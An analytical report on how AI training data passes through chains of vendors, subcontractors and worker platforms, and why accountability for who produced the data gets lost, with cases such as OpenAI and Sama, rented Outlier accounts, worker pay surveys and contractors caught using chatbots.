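# Layered data vendor chains and the loss of accountability over training data

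## How training data is bought and who handles it

Training data is the material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns, such as text, pictures, recordings, human judgements and simulated tasks. AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), gather some of this data themselves and buy much of the rest. Often the seller did not produce the data, and may have passed the work to a second firm, which passed it to a third, which paid people in several countries to do it. A vendor chain is the sequence of firms and people through which training data passes before a laboratory receives it. Anyone who later wants to know who produced a piece of data, or whose words it contains, has to trace it back through the chain, relying on the records each firm kept and passed on.

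### What laboratories buy

Language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude are first pretrained, which means they learn to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Much of that text is scraped, meaning software copied it in bulk from websites. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) names articles, forum posts and Wikipedia entries as typical material for early models, and argues that scraping alone no longer gives laboratories enough data.

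Laboratories can also use licensed collections for pretraining, paying whoever holds the material, such as a publisher or a picture library, for the right to train on it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) documents deals from 2020 to 2025 and distinguishes five ways of pricing them, from a fee per unit to a commission for new work. Most of the deals pay the original creators nothing. Sellers also offer material that nobody wrote for publication. In August 2026, according to Stepmark's *August 21st Newsletter* (2026), Google agreed to pay $10 million for the records of Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams chats, which works out to less than two cents per email or chat.

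After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. To help with this, people write demonstrations, each consisting of a request and a good response, and the laboratory trains the model to imitate the responses. This training is called supervised fine-tuning.

Preference data shapes a model less directly. A worker sees one request and two answers from a model, and picks the better one. The laboratory collects many such choices and trains a second model to predict them. The second model then scores the first one's answers during further training and rewards those it predicts people would like. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature on the trade, credits this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, with ChatGPT's humanlike fluency. The method matters for accountability because a worker's choice only slightly influences the scores and never reaches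 the main model as text that somebody could later find there.

The newest product is the RL environment, a simulated task with a grader, in which a model practises by reinforcement learning. For a report for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at environment start-ups and laboratories, nine through calls and nine in writing. In one of their examples, the model works in a copy of Excel. It gets raw sales figures and is told to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. The laboratory runs many attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. A single office-software environment might support hundreds of tasks. Laboratories also use environments as tests, and they keep successful attempts as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, so one purchase can enter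 training in more than one way.

Building simulated workplaces takes people who know the job. Dagher writes that for one recent evaluation suite, the vendor Mercor assembled 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, including former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers. They spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files.

### The parties, from the laboratory down

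The laboratory decides what its model lacks, writes instructions, pays, and receives files, without having to deal with the people who do the work. An Anthropic statement about its Claude 3 models, quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), describes the data work platforms the company uses as "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". In 2022, by contrast, an Anthropic research team hired people on the open marketplaces MTurk and Upwork and could report their age, education and ethnicity.

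The prime vendor is the firm that contracts directly with the laboratory. It is paid to turn the laboratory's specification into tasks, find people to do them, check their work and deliver the result. Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Turing all work as prime vendors.

Workers sign up, take tasks and collect their pay through a platform that usually has a different name from the prime vendor, even when the vendor owns it. Scale AI has two such subsidiaries, Outlier and Remotasks, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn. Other platforms take work from many clients. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that companies, call centres and start-ups recruit some workers, while most use global platforms such as Appen, Clickworker, Microworkers and UHRS, where they count as independent providers.

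A subcontractor does part of the prime vendor's work and has no contract with the laboratory. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours inside two Indian annotation centres and described how such an arrangement runs from day to day. A company they call Data Futures won projects from its headquarters in Bangalore and passed them to six affiliated centres in smaller cities and towns. Large projects occupied as many as 1,500 annotators in teams of eight to ten. Each evening the centre's managers sent the client a report of the tasks received, completed and left over, the number of annotators and the hours they had worked. The centre used a roster with names and employee numbers for its own planning. The study gives a rare view of what information passes up a vendor chain, which in this case was mostly counts. However, the fieldwork dates from 2022 and covers one company,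 whose clients were building things like cashierless shops and maps, so it is weak evidence for how a chatbot's training data moves today.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identified 17 companies that do annotation or content moderation on the continent. It found that some, including Sigma AI and Toloka AI, use African workers without having an office there. It also found that a data labeler's contract may call them a customer service representative.

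The worker receives instructions and a stream of tasks, often for cents apiece, and sends back judgements or text. One worker can work in several chains. AFP spoke to a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms.

The last party is the data subject, the person whose words, image, voice or records appear in the data. Data subjects may have no dealings with the vendor chain. For example, an airline employee who sent a colleague a Teams message in 2023 took no part in what happened to it afterwards.

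Other parties handle scraped and licensed material before it reaches model builders. A scraper copies pages and can record the address and date of each. A dataset compiler takes the output of one or more scrapers, removes duplicates and unwanted material, and releases the rest as a named dataset, with or without the addresses. A broker gets data from its holders and passes the files to buyers, along with a right to use them. Protege, the subject of Mascarenhas's *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers*, is a broker. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) classes firms that work between data suppliers and model builders as intermediaries, and warns that they can make supply chains considerably more complex as dependencies accumulate.

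### The market in 2026

Estimates of the market's size vary with what the estimator counts. AFP cites the consultancy Grand View Research, which valued the data labelling market at $3.8 billion in 2024 and expected it to exceed $17 billion within five years. Dagher reports that four US companies hold over 75 per cent of the market for purpose-built training data, but attributes the figure only to "one industry count", so it is best taken as a sign that a few companies hold most of the market.

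The vendors' own revenue figures should also be read with care. In July, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that Mercor, founded in 2023, put its annual recurring revenue at $2 billion. Financial documents seen by The Information show $614 million in gross revenue for the first half of the year. These figures can both be correct, because an annualised figure scales a recent period up to a year and Mercor was growing fast. An annual rate of $2 billion is about $167 million a month, while Mercor averaged $102 million a month over those six months. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the annualised figure had reached $3 billion by the end of October.

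These are all gross figures, and most of the money goes to contractors, who reportedly receive 60 to 70 per cent of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* of more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train models. Even at Sacra's $3 billion and a 70 per cent share, contractors would earn about $5.8 million a day in total, or little more than a dollar for each of the five million, so they cannot all be working at once.

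Its rivals are smaller but still large. Surge AI, which grew without outside investors, had more than $1 billion in annual revenue by July 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts its revenue for that year at $1.4 billion. The Information reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, increased its annualised revenue from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion. Scale AI told Forbes that its revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million, but it has been moving its investment from data labelling to applications for companies and government, so some of that revenue does not come from training data. Turing also sells training data, building on an older business in technical staffing.

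The buyers are just as concentrated. Makers of foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on, accounted for about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its top customers. Some American vendors also sell to Chinese laboratories.

Barber and Denain collected prices for RL environments. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Most single tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, while a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a product like Slack perhaps $300,000. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 was about $19 billion.

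There are hardly any figures on the subcontractors below the prime vendors. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used over 13,000 public documents, including news articles, press releases and company blogs, to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors. The map links Scale AI to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They acknowledge that such documents omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around the large model makers. The map probably misses many small subcontractors, such as a centre in a small Indian town that labels data for a vendor's vendor, because they have little reason to issue press releases.

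### Why laboratories outsource, and why vendors do it again

The most obvious reason laboratories use vendors is staffing. A laboratory may need a thousand people for two weeks and none the week after. One founder told Barber and Denain that the big vendors' main value is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire. Many of these workers are also specialists whom a laboratory has no other reason to employ. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* mentions interventional radiology and corporate law among the fields Mercor's specialists cover. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes laboratories using Mercor to get industry knowledge from former employees of firms that would not sell their own files. Cost is another reason, especially for simpler tasks, because most labellers live in low-wage countries.

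Secrecy is a more awkward reason to use a vendor. A vendor can hide a laboratory's name from the workers, and so from its competitors, but a vendor with several laboratories as clients also learns what each is trying to teach its models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, and customers reportedly stopped working with Scale that month (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A breach at Mercor in March 2026 gave laboratories another reason for caution. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing", and they list confidentiality among the motives, along with avoiding vendors' margins. An exclusive contract with a vendor is a compromise, at roughly four to five times the price.

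Vendors subcontract for much the same reasons that their clients outsource. An order may be more than the vendor's own workers can handle, or need a language none of them speaks. Clients of the Indian centres paid either for a number of people or for a volume of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day. Paying by volume makes subcontracting easy because the client hasn't specified who will do the work.

Founders and researchers told Barber and Denain that managing experts is harder than finding them, and one researcher asked how a buyer can be sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". A firm that subcontracts the work also hands over its supervision. The subcontractor may be a better manager, but the firm then gets a second-hand account of how the work was done.

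### The example order

In a hypothetical order, a laboratory buys 1,000,000 preference comparisons from a prime vendor. The prime vendor places the work with a worker platform, in this case an independent company, which splits it among 50 subcontractors. Each subcontractor's workers make 20,000 comparisons. If a worker makes 100 comparisons a day and the laboratory allows ten working days, the order needs 1,000 workers, or 20 at each subcontractor.

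Every party does its work honestly and passes on the comparisons and some totals, as its contract requires. The platform removes the account codes before it sends the comparisons up the chain. The prime vendor checks a sample, shuffles the rows and delivers one file. When the file is delivered, the parties know the following:

| Party | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Its instructions, the price, the prime vendor's name, all 1,000,000 choices | Which firms and people made the choices |
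| Prime vendor | The laboratory, the platform, the results of its own sample check | Which subcontractors took part, and who worked for them |
| Worker platform | The 50 subcontractors, and the account and time behind each choice | The laboratory's name, and who sat at each account |
| Each subcontractor | Its own staff, their shifts and its own 20,000 comparisons | The laboratory, the prime vendor and the other 49 firms |
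| Each worker | The instructions, the comparisons on the screen, the pay | Whose model the choices will train |

Any person whose words appear in one of the requests is a data subject, and knows nothing of the order.

Suppose that a month later an engineer at the laboratory finds something odd about row 612,345 and asks who made that choice. The answer is in the firms' records. The platform's log links the choice to an account and the account to a subcontractor, whose roster shows who was on shift. But the platform can't match the row number to its log because the prime vendor shuffled the file, and the laboratory has a contract with only one of the three firms.

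## What accountability means when many firms share the work

The engineer who asked about row 612,345 wanted to know who had made a choice, and no single firm in the chain could say. Whether that is a failure of accountability depends on what the word means, and Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) distinguish two senses in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. Accountability can be a virtue, meaning a quality that people praise in a firm, such as openness. It can also be a mechanism, in which one party gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, and the forum judges the account and may impose consequences.

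Accountability as a mechanism is the more useful sense for training data, because one can check whether its parts are in place. A firm is accountable for a piece of data only if three conditions hold: someone can trace a particular action on the data to the firm, the firm must explain to a forum what it did and why, and the forum can make the firm repair the damage or pay for it.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that accountability also requires specifying to whom the firm answers. A prime vendor that refunds a laboratory for bad data has answered to its customer, but a worker who was never paid for producing that data, or a person whose emails are in it, may have no forum in which to demand an answer.

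Accountability is easily confused with causal responsibility, legal liability and transparency. Suppose that one of the 50 subcontractors in the example order hurried its workers, who stopped reading and picked the longer answer every time. Its 20,000 comparisons, 2 per cent of the file, now teach the model that people like long answers. The subcontractor is causally responsible, perhaps along with whoever set a price that left no time for reading. The prime vendor may be legally liable because it sold the file, and it may owe the laboratory a remedy whether or not it knew about the problem. A page published by the platform about how it recruits subcontractors would provide transparency, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to answer a question about row 612,345.

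What a forum can demand also varies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* separates four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, for instance when the laboratory takes the file out of training. Repair restores the earlier state, here by retraining without the bad comparisons. Reparation is compensation, such as a refund, and prevention keeps the harm from happening. Each response must be achievable and needs consensus, which means the necessary parties agree or somebody compels them. In the altered order, a refund is achievable, but if nobody can tell which 20,000 rows are bad, repair is possible only by throwing away the whole file.

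### Many hands and the accountability horizon

The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, pointing out that groups write software and often include components that other people wrote. A common remedy is to hold the organisation responsible and let it work out internally who did what. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this remedy works less well when several organisations share the work, because each controls its own part but usually not the whole.

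Their paper is mainly about AI sold as an online service, where the supplier keeps running the component and can change it after the sale. Training data usually arrives as a file that stays the same, which makes it easier to inspect. But a subcontractor's part ends at delivery, and its team may have broken up before anyone has questions about the data.

They also coined the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see who does what. A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties those deal with, but may know nothing of the rest. They reached this generalisation by reasoning, not by surveying firms. In the example order the horizon is even closer, since neither the laboratory nor the prime vendor sees more than one step away.

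A firm's limited view of the chain affects what it records as well as what it knows. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a firm can't tell which records to keep, or in what form, if it doesn't know who might later demand an account from it. The platform in the example deleted the account codes from its delivery because no customer it knew of had asked for them. The limited view also restricts what people can find out under the law. The EU's highest court has confirmed that people have a right to know who received their personal data, but a firm that doesn't know the recipients' identities can give categories of recipient instead.

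### What engineers take to be their job

People at a firm may also not look far along the supply chain because they don't think it's their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, recruited through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and introductions from other participants. The interviewees lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and included university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals with over 100,000 workers.

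The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they almost always saw dealing with it as a job for people outside their own team. One engineer, who had built a translation demonstration from existing components, didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used because it was an open-source project. He thought the final responsibility for biased translations lay with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that the maker of one part can ignore how the others work inside. Modularity is good engineering, but they think it also teaches engineers to treat what they receive as inert supplies. When a company asked for ethics documentation, a team sometimes gave the task to a contractor.

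Two of the interviews concern data. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray images had been made, and said he didn't know what the machine looked like. The researchers thought better documentation would not have solved this, because he was badly placed to interpret it. In the other interview, a client had asked a computer vision team for what it called object tracking. One engineer watched the training footage and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would report people for taking breaks, and her team neglected the project until the client withdrew. She could work out the data's purpose from the footage, but a preference comparison shows two answers and a choice, so nobody could learn a subcontractor's working hours from it.

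The study is at best suggestive evidence about vendor chains. It concerns software modules, and the researchers did not interview buyers or sellers of training data. The sample was 27 volunteers, only one of them a woman, so the interviews can show that an attitude exists but not how common it is. Still, a laboratory's engineers receive data in much the way that the engineers in the study received code, and it would be surprising if they asked many more questions about it.

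### The argument that nobody can answer

These observations suggest an argument about data that passes through a long chain:

1. To answer for a piece of data, a party must know where it came from.
2. Each contract in the chain reveals only the next party.
3. No party has a reason to reveal more than its contract requires.
4. So no party can answer for the data as a whole.

Whether a laboratory needs to know where its data came from depends on what "answer for" covers. It needs to know the origin to explain what happened, and *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) accordingly lists traceability among the principles that make accountability workable. But it can compensate someone harmed by a file even if it could never name the file's makers.

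Knowing the origin of each row also helps a firm notice problems. Suppose honest workers pick the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, and the prime vendor checks 1,000 rows at random. About 20 of them come from the hurried subcontractor, whose workers always pick the longer answer. The vendor should then find about 608 longer answers instead of 600, but chance alone commonly moves that figure up or down by 15, so the file passes. If every row carried a code for its subcontractor, the vendor would see that one source had picked the longer answer 20 times out of 20, which honest workers would do about once in 27,000 tries.

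Each contract usually reveals only the next party, but there are exceptions. A vendor that owns its worker platform, as Scale AI does, can see the accounts behind the work if it chooses to. A customer can insist on a list of subcontractors. Outsiders can also find some links in public documents, as Cen and colleagues did. They checked 50 of the relationships in their map by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. Of the other five, one had the wrong status and four relied on sources they could no longer check. But about 80 per cent of the relationships they recorded in any month each rely on a single document, and many links to small subcontractors probably don't appear in any public document.

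Firms in a vendor chain have strong reasons to stay silent, though some also have reasons to reveal more. A vendor that names its subcontractors invites the customer to hire them directly and may supply evidence against itself. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes an invented case in which a firm updates software that transcribes doctors' speech, and the new version mistranscribes some medical terms spoken in certain accents. A second firm's model, which uses the transcripts to detect sepsis, then underestimates the risk to some patients, and hospitals stop using it. The second firm may not know that the first exists, and the first has little to gain from explaining what happened, since a clear trail could make it liable. The case is not based on interviews or fieldwork, so it shows that such incentives are plausible but not how real vendors behave.

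Firms also have reasons to be open about their work. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees thought that a reputation for responsible AI helped win sales. A subcontractor that did careful work would benefit from having records if a customer blamed it for another firm's work. Widder and Nafus suggest that customers should routinely ask suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the labellers earned a proper wage, as buyers of physical goods already do. They cite other researchers who consider this unrealistic for data brokers. I think firms usually benefit more from staying silent, but that a large customer could change this by asking these questions.

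Even if we grant all the premises, they show only that no single party can answer for the whole, and several parties might still do so together. In the example order, a court with power over every firm could combine their records, and would lack only a code linking each row to the platform's log. That code would be easy to add, but finding a forum with power over every firm is harder because chains cross borders. Cobbe and colleagues argue that companies extend them partly to take advantage of weaker laws elsewhere.

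### Three objections

The law could arguably restore accountability by holding the laboratory liable for everything it buys. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper lists several models of liability. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full sum from any one of the responsible parties. Under market share liability, producers pay in proportion to their sales when nobody can tell whose product did the harm. Each of 50 subcontractors with equal sales would bear 2 per cent of the cost, including the 49 that did nothing wrong.

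The objection is right about payment. Somebody would pay, and a laboratory that expected to pay would have a reason to look beyond its prime vendor. But until it looked, it could not explain what had happened. Cobbe and colleagues, discussing an early draft of the EU's AI Act, warn that a firm with duties it cannot carry out may pretend to have carried them out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which deals with chains of firms that build and deploy AI systems, instead proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That is fairer, but it requires the information that tends to get lost in the chain.

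Contracts often allocate duties between vendors and laboratories, and can give the laboratory a right to audit. Both can cite these terms in reply, but the contract between the laboratory and the prime vendor binds the parties that signed it, and workers and data subjects did not sign it. A contract also does not always settle who is legally responsible. In data protection cases, the EU's highest court has consistently put who actually controls the data above the contract's terms, though somebody has to sue or a regulator has to investigate before those facts come out.

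The reasons for secrecy deserve more sympathy than they usually get. Competitors can learn from a laboratory's instructions what its model does badly, and a vendor's list of specialists is much of what it has to sell. Workers who label descriptions of abuse may not want their names attached to the work. But accountability requires giving an account to a forum, which need not be the public. The platform could keep the names, pass on a code with each row of data, and reveal who is behind a code only to someone entitled to ask. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points to finance, where rules depend on different levels of secure transparency. A list of names can still leak, and workers have reason to worry about this after the breach at Mercor in March 2026.

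### OpenAI and Sama

Accountability also fails in short chains. In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI bought data work directly from Sama, an outsourcing firm that employed workers in Kenya. Billy Perrigo described the arrangement in TIME on 18 January 2023. According to excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023), in November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text snippets, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail. Workers labelled them to help OpenAI build a content filter for ChatGPT. The lowest paid earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023).

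According to Widder and Wong's (2023) summary, OpenAI responded to criticism of the pay partly by saying that it had outsourced the work to a firm, Sama, that managed the workers' pay and mental health. This is an example of the argument from contracts. Sama was the employer and did owe its workers the ordinary duties of one, but OpenAI had chosen both the vendor and the material that the workers read.

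Sama and OpenAI disagreed more sharply about images. TIME reported that Sama began a separate pilot project in February 2022 to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under US law. Sama delivered a batch of 1,400 and within weeks cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama said that the agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent additional instructions referring to illegal categories after the work had begun. It also said that its own staff had failed to put the request through the proper channels, and that it had dismissed people over this. OpenAI said that there had been a miscommunication and that it had never intended anyone to collect images of child sexual abuse. It said it could not confirm whether the files contained any because it had not opened them.

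Both firms were easy to identify, and both explained themselves to a reporter, who could publish their accounts but could not compel either firm to hand over its correspondence or compensate anyone. Both accounts may have been sincere, since one firm can send a list of categories that another mistakes for an order. Sama had collected the images, but that fact did not establish who had authorized it to do so. A forum would have needed the dated instructions and the names of the people who sent and accepted them.

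## Who produced the data

Sama employed the people who labelled OpenAI's text snippets, so it could have listed their names. A worker platform may be unable to do this, because it deals with accounts, and the person doing the work isn't always the person who opened the account. The record of who did a task can be lost at several points before the file is delivered. Reporters and researchers have documented most of these points, but the last one, the delivery of labels without any worker code, is mostly an inference.

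### How a worker drops out of the record

The person who made choice 612,345 in the example order did so on a website whose name may not lead to its owner. As of July 2024, Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) named the operator as Smart Ecosystem, Inc. and did not mention Scale AI, although the postal address it listed, 650 Townsend Street in San Francisco, was Scale AI's. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* for contributors now names Smart Ecosystem as an affiliate and covers Outlier along with its other platforms.

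Layered vendor chains make it harder for workers to learn which laboratory they are working for. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, they often don't know who will use their labels or for what. A worker who notices that the instructions reward wrong answers can tell the platform, but has no way to warn the laboratory.

Non-disclosure agreements keep workers from filling these gaps themselves. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 Communications Workers of America study of American data workers, lists "restrictive non-disclosure agreements" among the things that stop them from speaking up. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, granted anonymity to contractors on OpenAI projects because they weren't permitted to speak to the press. This is good evidence that such restrictions exist, but their effect on accountability is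 an inference. The platform still has its logs, but the agreement silences the one person who wouldn't need them to describe how the work was done.

A platform also has less control over its records of workers supplied by another firm. Under Outlier's 2024 policy, a business partner could set up accounts for its workers, and the partner's administrator might control the information in those accounts. A worker who wanted to see or correct that information had to ask the administrator.

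Subcontracting can put several more firms between a company and the people who produce its data. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli describes an American company that subcontracts recruitment to a Chinese platform, which subcontracts to a Japanese one, which subcontracts to a Spanish one, which recruits people in France. The firm with the French workers' names would then be three contracts away from the American company. Casilli says this may happen but names no firms, so his example doesn't show how common such chains are.

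Fieldwork by Chandhiramowuli and colleagues at two Indian annotation centres suggests why so little information about the workers passes up the vendor chain. Clients and managers assumed they could manage everything by counting it, including quality and performance as well as tasks and hours. The clients largely decided what to count. The resulting figures left out the discretion annotators used to decide hard cases, though the work could not be done without it. On this account, clients have no need to hide the workers, because their forms don't collect information about them. Fieldwork at two centres cannot prove so general an argument, but the centres' daily reports of headcounts and task totals are consistent with it.

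### Rented accounts

In all of these cases, somebody in the chain still has the worker's name. But when people rent or sell their accounts, the name on file is not that of the person who did the work.

Two reporters tested this market for *Scams and Shadow Workers*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that investigates automated systems. They first posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and connect through a residential proxy, a service that would make his internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. They then paid another seller $100 for a ready-made account and received nothing.

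In a second test, they posed as the owner of an Outlier account and offered 40 per cent of its earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer with them. One said he already worked on a Canadian's account for half the pay, and another showed images of work he had done on an Italian account. A third said he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

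The reporters never had a task done on a rented account, and their failed purchase suggests that some sellers have no accounts to sell. The tests show that people trade in accounts, but not what share of the work is done on them. Outlier would not say directly whether it can be certain that the person who signed up does the tasks. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them as necessary. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

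Rented accounts damage a record more than missing names do. An auditor can see that a field is empty, but if the platform's log links row 612,345 to a resident of Milan, the auditor has no reason to ask whether someone in Nairobi made the choice in that row using a rented account.

### What reaches the laboratory

In the example order, the platform removed the account codes before delivery. Real platforms may not always do this. Vendors don't publish the files they deliver, so outsiders can't tell how often it happens or which laboratories receive anonymous rows. Outlier's 2024 policy allowed it to share personal information with clients to show that it had confirmed a worker's identity. A laboratory could therefore learn that a check had taken place, but not necessarily who made each choice.

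### What workers say about their conditions

Most of what the public knows about working conditions comes from workers who agreed to talk. GIZ (2026), the German government's development agency, links the outsourcing of data work to constrained labour markets, high youth unemployment and weak regulation in poorer countries. The American study suggests that conditions can be poor in rich countries too. A union of workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 at length for the study.

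The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks. A worker with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

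Of the workers surveyed, 87 per cent also said that they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. These are the workers' own judgements, and people with grievances are probably more likely to answer a union's survey, so the true figures may be lower. But even if the share who regularly got tasks without adequate training were half as large, it would matter to a buyer who had paid for expert judgement.

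European workers at Outlier describe similar pressures. IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) reports on a study released on 15 October by DiPLab, a group of researchers on platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis for labour disputes. The two groups interviewed 35 people, most of them with university degrees. Average earnings were about €1,200 a month, some 30 per cent below the cost of living. Outlier released tasks in batches that several workers could see at once, and whoever clicked first got the task. Workers usually had about 20 minutes for each one, and the platform halved the pay of those who took longer. A former worker the magazine calls Clara said she finished each task as quickly as she could, because otherwise the others would take the next one.

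Unpaid training reduces earnings further. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language specialist in Portugal estimated the real hourly rate at Outlier to be about $4, counting all unpaid work, and an American worker estimated it to be below $5. With only two workers' estimates, this is better evidence that unpaid hours exist than of what a typical worker earns.

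Companies further up the chain set the terms that produce these conditions, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), an analysis published on 31 March by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies. It describes data work as essential but largely precarious and invisible. Tech Policy Press carries the companies' replies. Amazon said it works with suppliers to build respect for human rights into its supply chain. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling. Scale AI said contributors choose when and how much they work.

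All three replies could accurately describe company policy and still reveal little about a particular dataset. Appen's pay rates, for instance, don't show a buyer how long a worker had for a given task. In the same article, a researcher describes Brazilians who checked facts for Meta through Appen without adequate training, on subjects as complex as politics and the country's floods. A buyer could learn about the inadequate training from a training log or from the workers, but not from a pay policy.

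### When the worker is a chatbot

Some of the work that vendors sell as human judgement is produced by AI. Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can each involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of them said this happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

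Contractors who review other contractors' work are supposed to catch AI use. One document forbids them to use GPTZero or any other detector, on the grounds that detectors aren't reliable. It also forbids them to use AI, including Grammarly and automatic translation, for their own reviews. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and work submitted very quickly. They should judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue, and they must not tell a worker what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

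Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The dismissals support the claim that Mercor enforces its rule, but they also show that some contractors break it. Cox's handful of anonymous sources cannot establish how often this happens.

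Suppose that chatbots wrote 50 of 1,000 answers, and that reviewers in such a review catch 40 of those but also wrongly flag 2 per cent of the 950 human ones. They would flag 59 answers, including 19 that people wrote themselves. Nearly 99 per cent of the 941 answers that passed would be human-made, but nobody could identify the ten that chatbots wrote.

Preference data is harder to check because it contains no prose, so there is no odd punctuation to notice. If a worker pastes both answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends, the file records only a choice that an honest worker might also have made. Speed is a weak clue, since the worker can wait a minute before clicking. A laboratory that bought such data would be training its model partly on another model's preferences while believing they were people's. One of Cox's sources, who had worked for several AI companies, also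 admitted to choosing the worst answers on purpose, and those clicks would look equally normal.

When a vendor calls its data human-made, it is making a claim about how people worked, which often cannot be confirmed from the finished file. A contract that bans AI shows only what the vendor wanted, so evidence of what happened has to come from the work session, such as a record of which windows were open or whether somebody typed or pasted an answer. Even such a record isn't conclusive, because a worker can retype what a chatbot wrote on a phone.

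### What Outlier knows about its workers

Platforms do collect records of this kind, and five workers have challenged how one platform does it. On 27 October 2026 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed complaints on their behalf against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. noyb describes the complaints in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that they went to regulators in four countries because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. Austria received two complaints, and France, Italy and the Netherlands received one each.

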